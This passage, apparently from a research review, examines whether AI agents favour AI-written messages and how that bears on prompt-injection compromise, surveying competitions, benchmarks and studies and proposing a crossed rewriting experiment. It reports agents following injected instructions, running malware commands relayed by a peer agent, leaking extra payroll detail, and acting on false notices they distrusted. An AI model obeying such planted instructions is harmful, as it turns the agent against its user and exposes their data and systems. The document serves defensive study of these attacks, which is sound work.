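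Some of the successes were also dubious. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade. One participant got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the automated judge counted this as a success.

The 2026 competition that produced the 271,588 attempts covered only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, and published attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had unusual advantages because they could read the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to trigger.

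The 0.5% and 8.5% rates depend on who attacked the models as well as on the models themselves, because each rate is an average over participants, weighted by how many attempts each one made. In a made-up example, if skilled attackers succeed in 10% of attempts against a model and beginners in 1%, the pooled rate is 1.9% when skilled attackers make a tenth of the attempts and 5.5% when they make half. In the actual competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and all participants could choose which scenarios and anonymized models to attack.

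Participants also learn during a competition. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition after attackers had practiced for weeks, and the organizers warn that this may have inflated its compromise rate. In 2026, successful attacks on several models became more frequent after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants reused a method that had worked for someone else.

The measured rate depends just as much on which attacks are used. When the organizers of the 2026 competition reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, the rates ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done worst in the competition itself, did better than Qwen and one of Amazon's models in the rerun.

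Still, the broad ranking was similar in both tests, with Claude models the most resistant. Most models also had similar numbers of attackers, between 130 and 160, and success rates had no clear relation to those numbers. The large difference between Opus and Gemini is therefore probably real, but a difference of one or two percentage points could be due to who attacked which model. The same problem would affect any comparison of human with automated attackers, since the two groups may differ in skill, effort and choice of target.

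### Fixed attacks still depend on the setup

Researchers can remove self-selection by choosing the attacks themselves. *INFUSE* combined 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organizing files, with 56 attacks planted where the agent would find them while working. Agents worked through a command line in an isolated environment. Of the 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 used no added defense, and the average compromise rate in those runs was 19.6%. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

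The 3.2% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it is misleading because a spending limit cut many of the model's runs short. The agent may have stopped before it reached or acted on the attack. *INFUSE* warns against reading the figure as evidence of robustness. A favoritism study that took it at face value would treat the model as far more secure than the evidence supports.

The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the compromise rate. The researchers took 456 combinations of task and attack that had compromised a model in their own setup and replayed them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102, or 22%, worked again. The drop probably overstates the effect of the software, because some of the attacks would also have failed on a second run in the original setup.

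The agent's instructions also had a large effect. On a subset of attacks chosen for their high success, explicit warnings about injected instructions reduced the average compromise rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. An experiment comparing human-worded and AI-worded attacks therefore needs to use the same model version, tools, instructions and spending limit for both.

### One task with and without a hazard

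An agent may fail a task because of an attack or because the task was too hard. BACKDROP tells these cases apart by running each task in several matched worlds. One world, the *twin*, contains no hazard. Others add a single hazard each, and a *compound* world contains all of them. The user's instruction and the correct result are the same in every world.

In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to change the password of a payment app to a specific new one. The possible hazards are:

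- an email from a friend suggesting a different password
- an email from a lookalike address asking for the new password
- another friend's request for the password by text, which would require an app the agent doesn't need for the task
- an error message that doesn't reveal whether the password change went through.

Lia and Dipta built 3,678 worlds from 618 tasks and tested 16 models in them, for a total of 202,290 runs. On average, models completed 69.5% of tasks in the twin and 31.3% in the compound world. To measure what one hazard costs, they calculated the share of the model's original successes that disappears:

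cost = 1 − (pass rate with the hazard ÷ pass rate in the twin)

Requests from the user's contacts to change the task reduced successes by 42.2% on average, while injected instructions reduced them by 9.7%. The difference matters when choosing an attack, because the contacts' requests contain no technical trick and are ordinary messages from people who have no authority to change the user's instructions.

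BACKDROP tracks whether an agent did what a message asked separately from whether it failed its task, since an agent can fail without being compromised. In compound runs where the agent read the message, it followed a contact's request 46.2% of the time and an injected instruction 19.5% of the time.

Some of this apparent obedience is ordinary error. The program also flagged the action matching a contact's request in 7.1% of the runs where the message never reached the agent, because an agent can pay the wrong person by mistake. This background rate was 0.2% for injected instructions. An authorship experiment needs a similar baseline, although an error rate that is the same for both wordings would largely cancel out when their compromise rates are compared.

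The 46.2% may also overstate how easily agents would give in elsewhere. In 195 of the 206 scenarios, the researchers added a sentence to the user's request telling the agent to read recent messages first. An agent could reasonably take this as a hint that the messages contain relevant changes. Its general instructions were to do only what the user explicitly asked. A careful assistant would probably ask someone for confirmation, but the instructions also forbade that.

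BACKDROP's breakdown by sender looks like the place to find out whether agents obey AIs more than people. Lia and Dipta sorted the contacts' requests into five groups:

| Sender named in the message | Scenarios | Agent acted on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Family or household member | 89 | 40.3% |
| Friend | 46 | 47.8% |
| Other contact | 30 | 43.6% |
| Coworker or manager | 21 | 43.5% |
| Roommate | 14 | 39.3% |

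None of the senders was an AI, so the table provides no direct evidence about AI favoritism toward AI. Lia and Dipta list requests from other AI agents as future work.

It is also weak evidence that the sender's identity doesn't matter. The groups cover different tasks and requests, so differences in difficulty could hide a real effect of the sender. *ClawSafety* found a very large effect when it kept the attack's content the same. BACKDROP's matched worlds would suit a proper test. Researchers could add a version of each task in which the friend's AI assistant sends the same request, and compare it with the friend's own message.

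### Why legitimate requests belong in the test

An agent that does nothing has a compromise rate of zero and an authorship gap of zero, however strongly the underlying model favors AI. Lia and Dipta ran a do-nothing agent in every world to check for a related error, in which planting a hazard accidentally completes part of the task. They dropped one scenario that failed this check.

Less extreme versions of the do-nothing agent are common. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that older tests reward agents for ignoring everything outsiders tell them. In AgentDojo, a widely used test with simulated email, banking and travel tasks, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Real work involves many harmless outside instructions, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

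Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following at least one helpful instruction from a third party, and combined them with attacks to make 560 test cases. In these tests, several defenses that had looked nearly perfect on AgentDojo kept the agent from doing much of its job. Two filters distinguished helpful instructions from malicious ones so poorly that task completion fell almost to zero.

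Evaluations usually also report how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without attacks, as AgentDojo does according to *IPIGuard* (2025). *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends publishing task performance together with attack outcomes. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a low compromise rate of 8.4%, but its task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs but was compromised in 26.3%, often because it treated the injected instructions as a necessary step in the work.

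Besides the overall completion rate, a study of favoritism needs to measure how often the agent fulfills legitimate requests that resemble the attacks and come in the same two wordings. Suppose suppliers ask the purchasing agent for documents that the employee has told it to share. It fulfills 70% of these requests in human wording and 78% in AI wording, while the attack succeeds 12% and 20% of the time (all invented figures). AI wording would then have made the agent more compliant in general, which is the expected effect of favoritism but could also result from clearer writing.

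If AI wording made the attack succeed more often but not the legitimate requests, favoritism would be a less plausible explanation, because the AI version might just have disguised a suspicious request better. If the agent refused nearly all requests from outsiders, including legitimate ones, finding no difference between AI-written and human-written requests would be little evidence about whether it is biased.

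### When almost no attack succeeds

A *floor effect* occurs when nearly all rates are so close to zero that a test can't show differences between them. This is already a problem with strong models. In BACKDROP, Claude Fable 5.1 followed roughly 0% of the injected instructions it read, and GPT-6 Astra followed about 1%. Lia and Dipta ran ten AgentDojo tasks four times each on three models, and AgentDojo's standard attack failed in all 40 runs on each model. Comparing human and AI wordings of that attack would have given a rate of zero for both.

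When attacks rarely succeed, detecting a difference between wordings takes many trials. Suppose human-worded attacks succeed 0.5% of the time and AI wording raises the rate to 0.75%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an experiment would need about 15,600 attempts per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the same relative increase from 20% to 30%, about 290 attempts per wording would be enough. Even a hypothetical result of 12 disclosures in 100 trials with one wording and 20 in 100 with the other would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12).

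The experiment needs fewer runs if it uses attacks that sometimes work. Attacks that almost always succeed are no better than attacks that never do, because AI wording cannot raise a rate that is already near 100%. Plausible requests from known contacts are good candidates. Fable 5.1 acted on 37% of those it read and GPT-6 Astra on 20%, so a change in wording could raise or lower the rate. On the ten AgentDojo tasks, the three models carried out such requests in 24, 24 and 34 of 40 runs.

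Selecting attacks because they worked before can bias the comparison. In the 2026 competition, successful attacks often failed when the organizers reran them on the same model. If researchers collected successful human-written attacks, had a model rewrite them and tested only the rewrites, the rewrites would look worse partly because some of the originals had succeeded by chance. Running both versions again would fix this problem, but the selection would still favor requests that work well in human wording. A fairer method is to try both wordings in a pilot, keep the requests whose average success rate across the two is moderate, and exclude the pilot runs from the final result.

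## What do existing experiments say about a link?

Several published experiments test part of the chain that would lead from favoritism to compromise. They vary a message's apparent sender, the channel it arrives through, or how much an agent trusts the sender, and then record a judgment or an action. None of the experiments described here sent the same harmful request through the same channel, once from a human and once from an AI, but some still help estimate how large an effect AI authorship could have.

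### One attack by three routes

*The Dark Side of LLMs* reports the result that looks most like favoritism toward AI. Models ran commands for other agents after refusing them from users. The researchers tried to make agents install malware on test machines by delivering the same malicious command in three ways. On the direct route, the command was in the user's prompt. On the document route, the researchers hid it in a file that the agent searched while answering an ordinary question. On the peer route, one agent read the tampered file and could then call on a second agent, which had command-line access.

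Two versions of the study give very different shares of models compromised:

| Version | Models tested | Direct | Retrieved document | Peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 17 | 41.2% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
| Later | 18 | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |

In the earlier version, the peer route compromised twice as many models as the direct route. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, refused the direct command but ran it when it came from a peer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the direct command and refused the peer's. If the two routes were equally dangerous, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the difference is probably real.

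In the later version, the peer route compromised 18 models and the direct route 17. The gap is small partly because the researchers now tried six prompts on each route and counted a model as compromised if any of them worked, which hides differences between the routes.

Results for a single prompt are more informative. With the prompt that worked best overall, the peer route compromised all 18 models and the average across all three routes was 85.2%, so the other two routes must have averaged about 78%. No prompt compromised more than 14 models (77.8%) through a document, so the direct route must have compromised at least 14 with this prompt. This means the peer route compromised at most four more models than the direct route.

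The agents on the two routes had different jobs, although the researchers argue that their setup isolates trust between agents as the only relevant factor. On the peer route, the standing instructions told the receiving agent that other agents would invoke it "to complete specific operations", and its only role was to carry out what they asked. On the direct route, the instructions described a technical assistant whose users might send text, explanations or commands. In the earlier version, the direct request also asked the agent to check whether the text looked malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. The agents may therefore have refused direct requests and obeyed peer requests because of these instructions, not because the peer was an AI.

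The first agent may also have changed the message. The hidden text in the file stressed urgency and told the reader not to ask for confirmation. The first agent could have passed on a plainer request, which would have looked less suspicious to the second.

No human sent the command by the peer route. The second agent might have complied just as often with a human colleague in the first agent's position, if its instructions had said that colleagues would invoke it. The experiment is good evidence that an attack's success depends on the channel and the agent's role, but weak evidence about AI authorship, which never varied separately from either.

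### How much credit does an AI source get?

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, came closer to isolating the source, though they measured opinions rather than actions. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded each model's preferred answer on a seven-point scale. Then they asked again, but said the previous answer had been a different number. They attributed this planted answer to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model came to prefer the planted answer to its original one.

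| Model | Model itself | User | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61.2% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |

Another AI had the least influence in seven of the eight models. The exception, Qwen-3.7-Max, treated the user and the other AI almost alike. Averaged over all eight, the planted answer won 12 points less often when it came from another AI than from the user. In the four newest models (the last four in the table), the difference was under three points.

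This is the opposite of what AI-AI favoritism predicts, but developers train models to help users and follow their wishes, so models have a particular reason to defer to a user's view. Most attackers are strangers, so a fairer comparison would be between an unknown person and an unknown AI.

A smaller test helps to distinguish favoring the user from penalizing AI. On 20 of the dilemmas, Wang and Koch showed four models the planted answer as "an earlier response", with no source. GPT-4o adopted it in 10.8% of trials, close to the 12.9% when it was attributed to another AI and well below the 29.0% when it was attributed to the user. So GPT-4o seems to give extra weight to users, and an AI label makes little difference. In GPT-5.4-mini, the AI label lowered the rate from 23.3% with no source to 7.5%. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, the differences between an AI source and no source were too small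 to interpret. None of the four models clearly favored answers attributed to AI over answers with no source.

Soffer and colleagues found that models agreed slightly more with mistaken peers labeled as AI assistants, but their experiment compared these peers with human participants, who have no special authority over the model, and used questions with correct answers. The type of question could matter. When Wang and Koch repeated another of their own experiments with factual questions, the pattern they had found for moral questions mostly disappeared, although they had only 17 factual items. An email asking for a confidential contract is neither a moral dilemma nor a factual question, so it isn't obvious which result better predicts how a model would respond to it.

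The large effect in the table came from presenting a planted answer as the model's own. GPT-4o accepted such answers in 91% of trials, although it had given a different answer shortly before. In a follow-up with four models, removing the word "your" from the prompt lowered the rate, while removing "Note that" made no significant difference. Similarly, the judges in Chae and colleagues' study gave higher ratings to anything labeled as their own selection. An attacker who could plant a false record of the agent's own earlier decision might therefore gain more than one who posed as another AI, at least against older models.

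Once a model had accepted a planted answer, the answer's source had little effect on whether the model kept it. Wang and Koch tested this by arguing for the model's original view. GPT-4o kept the planted answer in about a quarter of cases, whichever source the prompt had named, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 47%. If the same holds for agents, a sender's identity would affect whether an agent accepts a false claim but not how easily someone can correct that claim later.

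### Do agents act on messages they distrust?

If AI authorship made a message more credible, it would increase compromises only if credibility affects what the agent does. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both credibility and action in *Beyond Belief*. They used language models to help write 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organization. Some false notices asked for passwords or payments, and others announced changed times, places or procedures. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, they then received a user's request to act on the notice, along with simulated tools for payments, web forms, messages and calendars.

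Models often acted on notices they distrusted. When they had rated a notice 3 or lower, they still took the harmful action between 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the time. In a more extreme example from *The Dark Side of LLMs*, at least three models ran the direct command after recognizing it as malicious.

These figures overstate how readily an agent obeys a stranger, because the user had explicitly asked for the action. In a variant where the user only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their original level, and from 67% to 27% among distrusted notices. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. The 27% figure is more relevant to the purchasing agent, whose user never asked it to send the contract.

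Compliance also depended on the type of request. Gemini refused every false notice that asked for passwords or payments, but acted on 48% of those about schedules and procedures, despite giving them an average rating of only 1.7. Perhaps it acted on these because a wrong calendar entry would do little harm. The models also had no way to check whether a meeting had moved, so doing what the user asked was sometimes reasonable.

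Credibility ratings still predicted action in four of the five models, with each additional point multiplying the odds of a harmful action by 2.3 to 16.9. Some of this association probably reflects the mix of notices, since requests that resemble familiar scams get both lower ratings and more refusals. Among the notices about schedules and procedures, the four open-weight models acted on 93% to 99%, and their ratings didn't significantly predict which notices they acted on.

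An experiment that changed credibility directly gives a better estimate of its effect. Kanaan and colleagues added typical signs of a scam to 395 notices while keeping the claims and requested actions the same. The average credibility rating fell by 0.96 points, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Notices that the models now rated 1 or 2 still led to harmful actions 64.6% of the time. A one-point drop in the rating therefore corresponded to a drop of about five percentage points in harmful actions, at least when the user had asked for the action.

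Warnings had a similarly uneven effect. Telling models to expect false notices improved all five models' ability to distinguish false notices from genuine ones. It also reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 points in four of them, but Qwen3-14B's rate fell only from 99% to 97%. Gemini's rate fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%, so part of its improvement came from acting less often overall.

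Kanaan and colleagues also made a rough comparison by authorship, testing the same models on 204 real attacks from archives. About half were scam text messages, and the rest were false claims that fact-checkers had collected. The models rated the AI-generated notices 1.06 points more credible than the scam texts, but did not act on them significantly more often (an estimated difference of one percentage point, with a 95% interval from −4 to +7).

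This is weak evidence that AI-written attacks gain credibility without gaining success. At about five percentage points per rating point, the extra credibility should have raised harmful actions by only about five points, which is within the interval. The notices and the scam texts also differed in topic, format and request. Regardless of who wrote the notices, the models may have found them more credible because they came from plausible organizations and weren't about suspicious parcel deliveries or prizes.

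The most important result for experiment design may be that asking the model to rate a message changed its behavior. When Kanaan and colleagues left the rating question out, harmful actions rose by 15 points on average, and by 27 points for password and payment requests. An experiment that asked a defender to rate a message before observing its actions would therefore make the defender look safer than it is. The question could also shrink the authorship gap, because a model that first judges a message may rely less on superficial cues, just as reasoning weakened the label effect in Soffer and colleagues' study. Experiments should therefore measure favoritism and compromise in separate conversations.

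### Does a tendency measured in conversation predict later behavior?

A favoritism score would be a useful warning only if a bias in judgments carried over to actions in a different task. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion has a similar carryover effect. An agent stated its view on a controversial topic, such as research on altering the climate. It then received either arguments for the opposite view or a message on a neutral topic, such as a cookie recipe. The agent restated its view and then did an unrelated task, either writing code or researching a topic on the web.

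The persuasive conversation seemed to change how the agents worked. They spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more sites than agents that had read the neutral message. Their coding took about half as long, 25 seconds instead of 51.

Persuasion probably did not cause all of this. Agents that had received no extra message finished the coding task in 21 seconds and visited 2.5 sites, close to the 2.4 sites visited by agents in the persuasive condition. Agents that had read the neutral message visited fewer, at 2.1 sites, so that message may have changed behavior more than the arguments did. The increase in web activity was also similar whether or not the agent had changed its mind.

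Jeong and colleagues then asked whether more persuadable agents changed their behavior more. They varied the agents' personas and the persuasion tactics. For each combination, they measured the share of trials in which the agent's change of mind lasted and the difference in its later behavior. They found no reliable relationship between the two on any measure of coding or web research.

This is a reason not to assume that a score from one setting predicts behavior in another, as is the mismatch Bo and colleagues found between trust ratings and bets. It isn't strong evidence against a link between favoritism and compromise, because the behavior was harmless and a persuadable agent has no obvious reason to search more websites about quitting smoking. The persuadability scores also varied little between tactics, which makes a correlation hard to detect. In the main model, GPT-4.1 nano, lasting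 changes of mind ranged only from 63% to 69% across the five tactics, although the personas added some variation. Language models wrote all the persuasive arguments, so the experiment can't show whether human arguments would have had a different effect.

A favoritism score would measure something closer to the outcome, because an agent that gives AI messages more credit has a direct reason to follow them. But the result is still a reason to test whether the score predicts which actual attacks succeed before using it to choose a model.

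### Status and trust between agents

Agents also respond to rank when no AI label is involved. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* paired personas such as a school principal and a teacher, or a lab director and a technician. One persona made an unsafe request, and a separate model judged whether the other complied. Across six models, compliance was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points higher when the requester had the higher status. In GPT-4.1, it rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. In separate conversations on everyday topics, higher-status personas were also 1.6 to 6.4 points more persuasive.

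These differences are about as large as the four-point effect that Soffer and colleagues found for an AI label, so a small imbalance in rank between human and AI senders could create a false authorship gap or hide a real one. The estimates are rough, though. For one Qwen model, the compliance gap is 3.4 points in one of the study's tables and 1.8 in another.

The design also changed the requester's and the answering agent's roles together. When the requester was a principal, the agent was a teacher, and vice versa. The additional compliance could therefore come from the requester's high status or the agent's low status. The peer route in the malware study has the same ambiguity, because the receiving agent's instructions cast it as a subordinate.

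Instructions could also nearly remove the effect in GPT-5. When the researchers described the effect and told the model to avoid it, compliance fell below 0.5% for requesters of either rank. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B changed much less. Instructions also shifted the models' bias by differing amounts in the hiring experiments with résumé summaries.

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) directly set an agent's trust in another agent to low, medium or high. The first agent guarded sensitive information, and the second asked it for help with a task. In one scenario, the second agent acts as a project manager and needs a team's total payroll for a budget. The guarding agent should give the total, but might add names and individual salaries. The researchers counted how often it revealed more than the task required.

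| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The increase is large in every model, and the harm is close to that of sending out a confidential contract. But the trust setting, besides describing the other agent, was also designed to make the guarding agent less strict about refusing and verifying requests and to let it include more detail in its answers. An agent with looser disclosure rules will disclose more, so the experiment's design produced part of the result.

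The software used to coordinate the agents mattered about as much as trust. With DeepSeek at the low-trust setting, the guarding agent revealed too much in 12% of conversations under one system and 38% under another. This 26-point difference is about as large as the average increase from low to high trust across the three systems tested.

Both agents in each conversation were AIs, so the experiment can't show that an AI requester gets more trust than a person would. BACKDROP's breakdown had the opposite limitation, since none of its senders was an AI. Xu and colleagues' results do support the claim that sensitive information is more likely to leak if a system gives other agents more trust and that trust loosens its rules. Whether models trust a requester more and loosen their rules on their own because it is an AI remains untested.

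### Which steps of the chain have support

The last step, from credit to action, has the best support. Lasnier and colleagues made injected instructions succeed less often by lowering a model's internal tendency to rely on text. The scam-cue experiment found an effect in the same direction, but a much smaller one. The two results are compatible, because changing a model's internal activations can alter its behavior far more than changing a few phrases in an email.

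There is also good evidence that models respond to a stated source. It is doubtful that models give a message *more* credit because it comes from an AI, which is the step that would connect these findings. Soffer and colleagues found a small bonus for AI sources, but neither Wang and Koch nor Nahar and colleagues found a clear one. These results are evidence against a large, general bonus for AI labels, though a small one in some situations remains possible.

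By a rough calculation, the resulting authorship gap could be small. In Popov's tests, AI filenames changed the average score by at most about 2% of the scale, or about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. If one rating point corresponds to five percentage points of harmful action, an AI label that helped the attacker by this much would raise the compromise rate by about 0.6 percentage points. Detecting an increase from 20% to 20.6% would take about 70,000 attempts per label, using the same formula and thresholds as before.

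The calculation combines results from different models and tasks, and it could easily be several times too high or too low. An AI label might also affect actions without changing a credibility rating, for example if an agent has learned to execute other agents' requests automatically. Still, an experiment with a few hundred attempts per label would probably miss an effect of this kind.

General suggestibility looks like a more promising predictor than favoritism of which models attackers can compromise. In the table of planted opinions, models sided with the answer attributed to the user in 11% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, and with the answer attributed to another AI in 7% to 61%. The models that yielded most to one source also tended to yield most to the other. In a separate experiment, Wang and Koch had three copies of a model argue against a fourth. The two less capable models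 lost most of their confidence in their original answer in 91.5% of trials, compared with 41.5% for the five more capable ones. Researchers who measured only responses to AI messages could mistake this suggestibility for favoritism.

The question of a link is more open for author style than for labels. Models' preference for AI-written product descriptions was far stronger than any of the label effects on credibility described here, and an attacker can use AI wording without revealing that an AI is involved. Only the comparison of generated notices with archived scams bears on wording, and it also changed the content of the messages.

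## How can the author of an attack be varied while its content stays the same?

A difference in success rate between human-written and AI-written attacks is evidence of favoritism only if the attacks are otherwise the same, which is hard to arrange. A model asked to write a fraudulent email may invent a better pretext, add reasons or write three times as much. Any of these could make the attack more successful even if the agent has no preference for AI.

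### Four things "AI-authored" can mean

"AI-authored" can refer to four features of an attack:

- the strategy, if an AI devised the pretext and the arguments
- the author style, if an AI chose the wording
- the author label, if the message states that an AI wrote or sent it
- the channel, if the message arrives by a route that AIs use, such as a message from another agent.

Attacks often have some of these AI features but not others. A scammer may think of a pretext, have a chatbot write the email, sign it with a real supplier's name and send it to an ordinary inbox. Only the style of that attack is AI. A message from a hijacked AI agent may have all four features. If the hijacked agent's message works better, comparing the two attacks won't show which feature made the difference. The malware experiments with peer agents had this problem, because the channel and the receiving agent's role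 changed along with the sender.

Social scientists who study discrimination face a similar problem. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) argues for treating race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can vary separately. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) recommends studying perceived traits rather than actual ones, since an experimenter can't change a person's race but can change what an employer believes about it. Similarly, a defender agent never observes who wrote a message. It can infer authorship only from the content, wording, label and channel, and researchers can change each of these.

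### Changing only the label

Hiring research offers a well-tested way to change only a label. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a name typical of white or Black Americans, so the same résumé could carry either kind of name. Résumés with white names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with Black names.

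In earlier experiments, called audit studies, researchers sent pairs of actors to apply for jobs in person. Critics objected that training can't make two people identical in every way an employer might notice, and that the actors knew the study's purpose and might change their behavior because of it. Paper résumés avoid both problems, and so do emails in which only the author label changes.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also asked 30 people about each name and dropped names that people did not readily link to the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for example, were distinctively Black names in birth records, but many people did not perceive them that way. Researchers who label emails should likewise check their labels by asking the defender model, in separate conversations, what kind of sender each one describes.

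A name can also carry unwanted information. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that employers might read some names as signs of social class, though they found little relationship between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name. AI labels might similarly signal authority. "Automated purchasing system" describes the sender's role as well as identifying it as an AI, so the human label has to describe the same role, such as "purchasing clerk".

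Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran a similar swap on 24 language models in *PowerBench*. They wrote requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, then made a second version of each in which the user claimed to be an AI agent. This claim roughly doubled the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals). It multiplied the odds by 1.43 for control requests, which models also tend to refuse but which don't shift power.

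This is evidence against favoritism toward AI labels, and it comes from requests rather than ratings of text. But an AI seeking power may seem more alarming than a person seeking it, so the label probably changed what the request meant. The smaller effect on the control requests may better predict how the label would affect responses to an ordinary fraudulent email. The requests also came from the model's own user, and the models only gave advice, so an agent might treat a stranger's email differently.

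Labels can have large effects on how agents act. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an agent delegated work to four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. Reversing the labels showing which subagents belonged to the agent's own model family raised the share of tasks in which the agent obtained the harmful subagent's response from 25.9% to 74.6%. The share in which that response determined what was done rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

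All the subagents were AIs, so the experiment provides evidence about own-model preference, not about preference for AIs over humans. In some comparisons, the set of subagents changed along with the label, which could explain part of the increase. An experiment on authorship would have to use the same models under both labels.

### Changing the wording with a crossed rewriting design

Researchers can swap a label by editing one line, but to change the style they have to rewrite the whole message, which can change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *RATE*, where they studied how much a text's sentiment affects its score from a reward model, a model that scores other models' answers during training. They had GPT-4o rewrite negative texts as positive ones and the reverse, but it also fixed nearly all the typos, so both changes affected the score.

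Rewriting a text with GPT-4o also removed its typos, so Reber and colleagues rewrote each text twice. If the original was negative, they produced a positive version, turned that back into a negative one, and compared the two rewrites. Neither rewrite had the original's typos, so the typos did not affect the comparison.

The following design applies the same idea to attacks. It is this reference's own construction, not a published method.

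1. Researchers choose scenarios in a simulated workplace and fix the harmful action, the channel and the facts the attacker knows.
2. For each scenario, a person devises one attack and a model devises another, without seeing how the defender responds.
3. A different person and a model each rewrite both attacks. The defender receives only these four rewrites, never the originals.
4. For each run, a random draw decides whether the message has no author label, a human label or an AI label. Some labels are therefore false.

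Each scenario yields four texts and 12 combinations of text and label. Suppose the compromise rates, averaged over the labels, are as follows (invented figures):

| Who devised the attack | A person rewrote it | A model rewrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% | 13% |
| Model | 17% | 20% |

The effect of style is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of strategy is the average difference between the rows:

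style = ½ [(13 − 10) + (20 − 17)] = 3 points

strategy = ½ [(17 − 10) + (20 − 13)] = 7 points

A simpler study comparing all-human attacks with all-AI attacks would find a gap of 10 points. Attributing the whole gap to the agent's preference for AI prose would overstate the effect of style more than threefold.

Even when a person devised the attack, a person also rewrites it, so that the human and AI wordings are both second drafts. Any rewrite can drop a detail or polish an awkward sentence, and if only the AI wording were a rewrite, such changes would look like an effect of AI.

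The design doesn't cancel every side effect. The proof behind the method of Reber and colleagues assumes that incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. But human and model rewriters will certainly make different incidental changes, since correct spelling is one feature that distinguishes AI text. Researchers have to decide whether spelling counts as part of author style. They could measure its effect by adding a version of each human text with only the spelling corrected.

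The proof also assumes that incidental changes add the same amount to the score regardless of the rest of the text. This seems doubtful for attacks, because a typo might ruin an email that claims to come from a bank but make a colleague's hurried note more believable. Researchers should therefore report the effect of style separately for different kinds of scenario.

The experiment also needs many writers, because comparing one person with one model would reveal little about humans and AIs in general. The in-person audit studies had the same weakness, where a single badly matched pair of actors could determine the result. Perhaps 20 people of varied backgrounds and several models would be enough for a first study. The people would have to write under supervision, since many would otherwise use a chatbot.

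### What has to match

The two rewrites of an attack should match in everything except style:

- **Requested action.** Both ask for the same document, sent to the same address.
- **Facts.** Neither adds or drops a name, date or detail about the company.
- **Arguments.** Both give the same reasons, with no added flattery, urgency or claim of permission.
- **Force.** A demand remains a demand, and a suggestion remains a suggestion.
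- **Length.** Both stay within the same narrow range of words.
- **Format.** Both use plain text with the same number of paragraphs, and the request appears in the same place.

When a person and a model each devise an attack, the arguments will differ, because they are part of the strategy. The requested action and the available facts should still be the same.

Some published studies of style only partly matched these features. Xu and colleagues removed the human-written summary from each résumé and had models write a new one from the rest. The candidate's history stayed the same, but a model could pick more impressive facts from it than the human had. An attack's content is more likely to stay the same if the rewriter is given the finished message and a checklist of its contents.

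In an early draft of their study, Laurito and colleagues report that models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones until the prompt limited the length. Xu and colleagues had their models write between 32 and 84 words, the range of the middle half of the human summaries. Laurito and colleagues' first prompt for product descriptions told the models to make the product attractive, and the descriptions were overstated compared with the human ones. A model told to write a "convincing" email would probably add arguments in the same way.

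How forcefully a request is worded can affect whether an agent complies. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents follow a rule when the verb is "must", "should" or "recommend". Llama 4 and two other models complied about equally with all three, while compliance by Grok and DeepSeek fell sharply when the wording was weaker than a command. If a model rewrote a person's "send me the contract" as "it would be helpful to have the contract", the attack could fail just because the wording was weaker.

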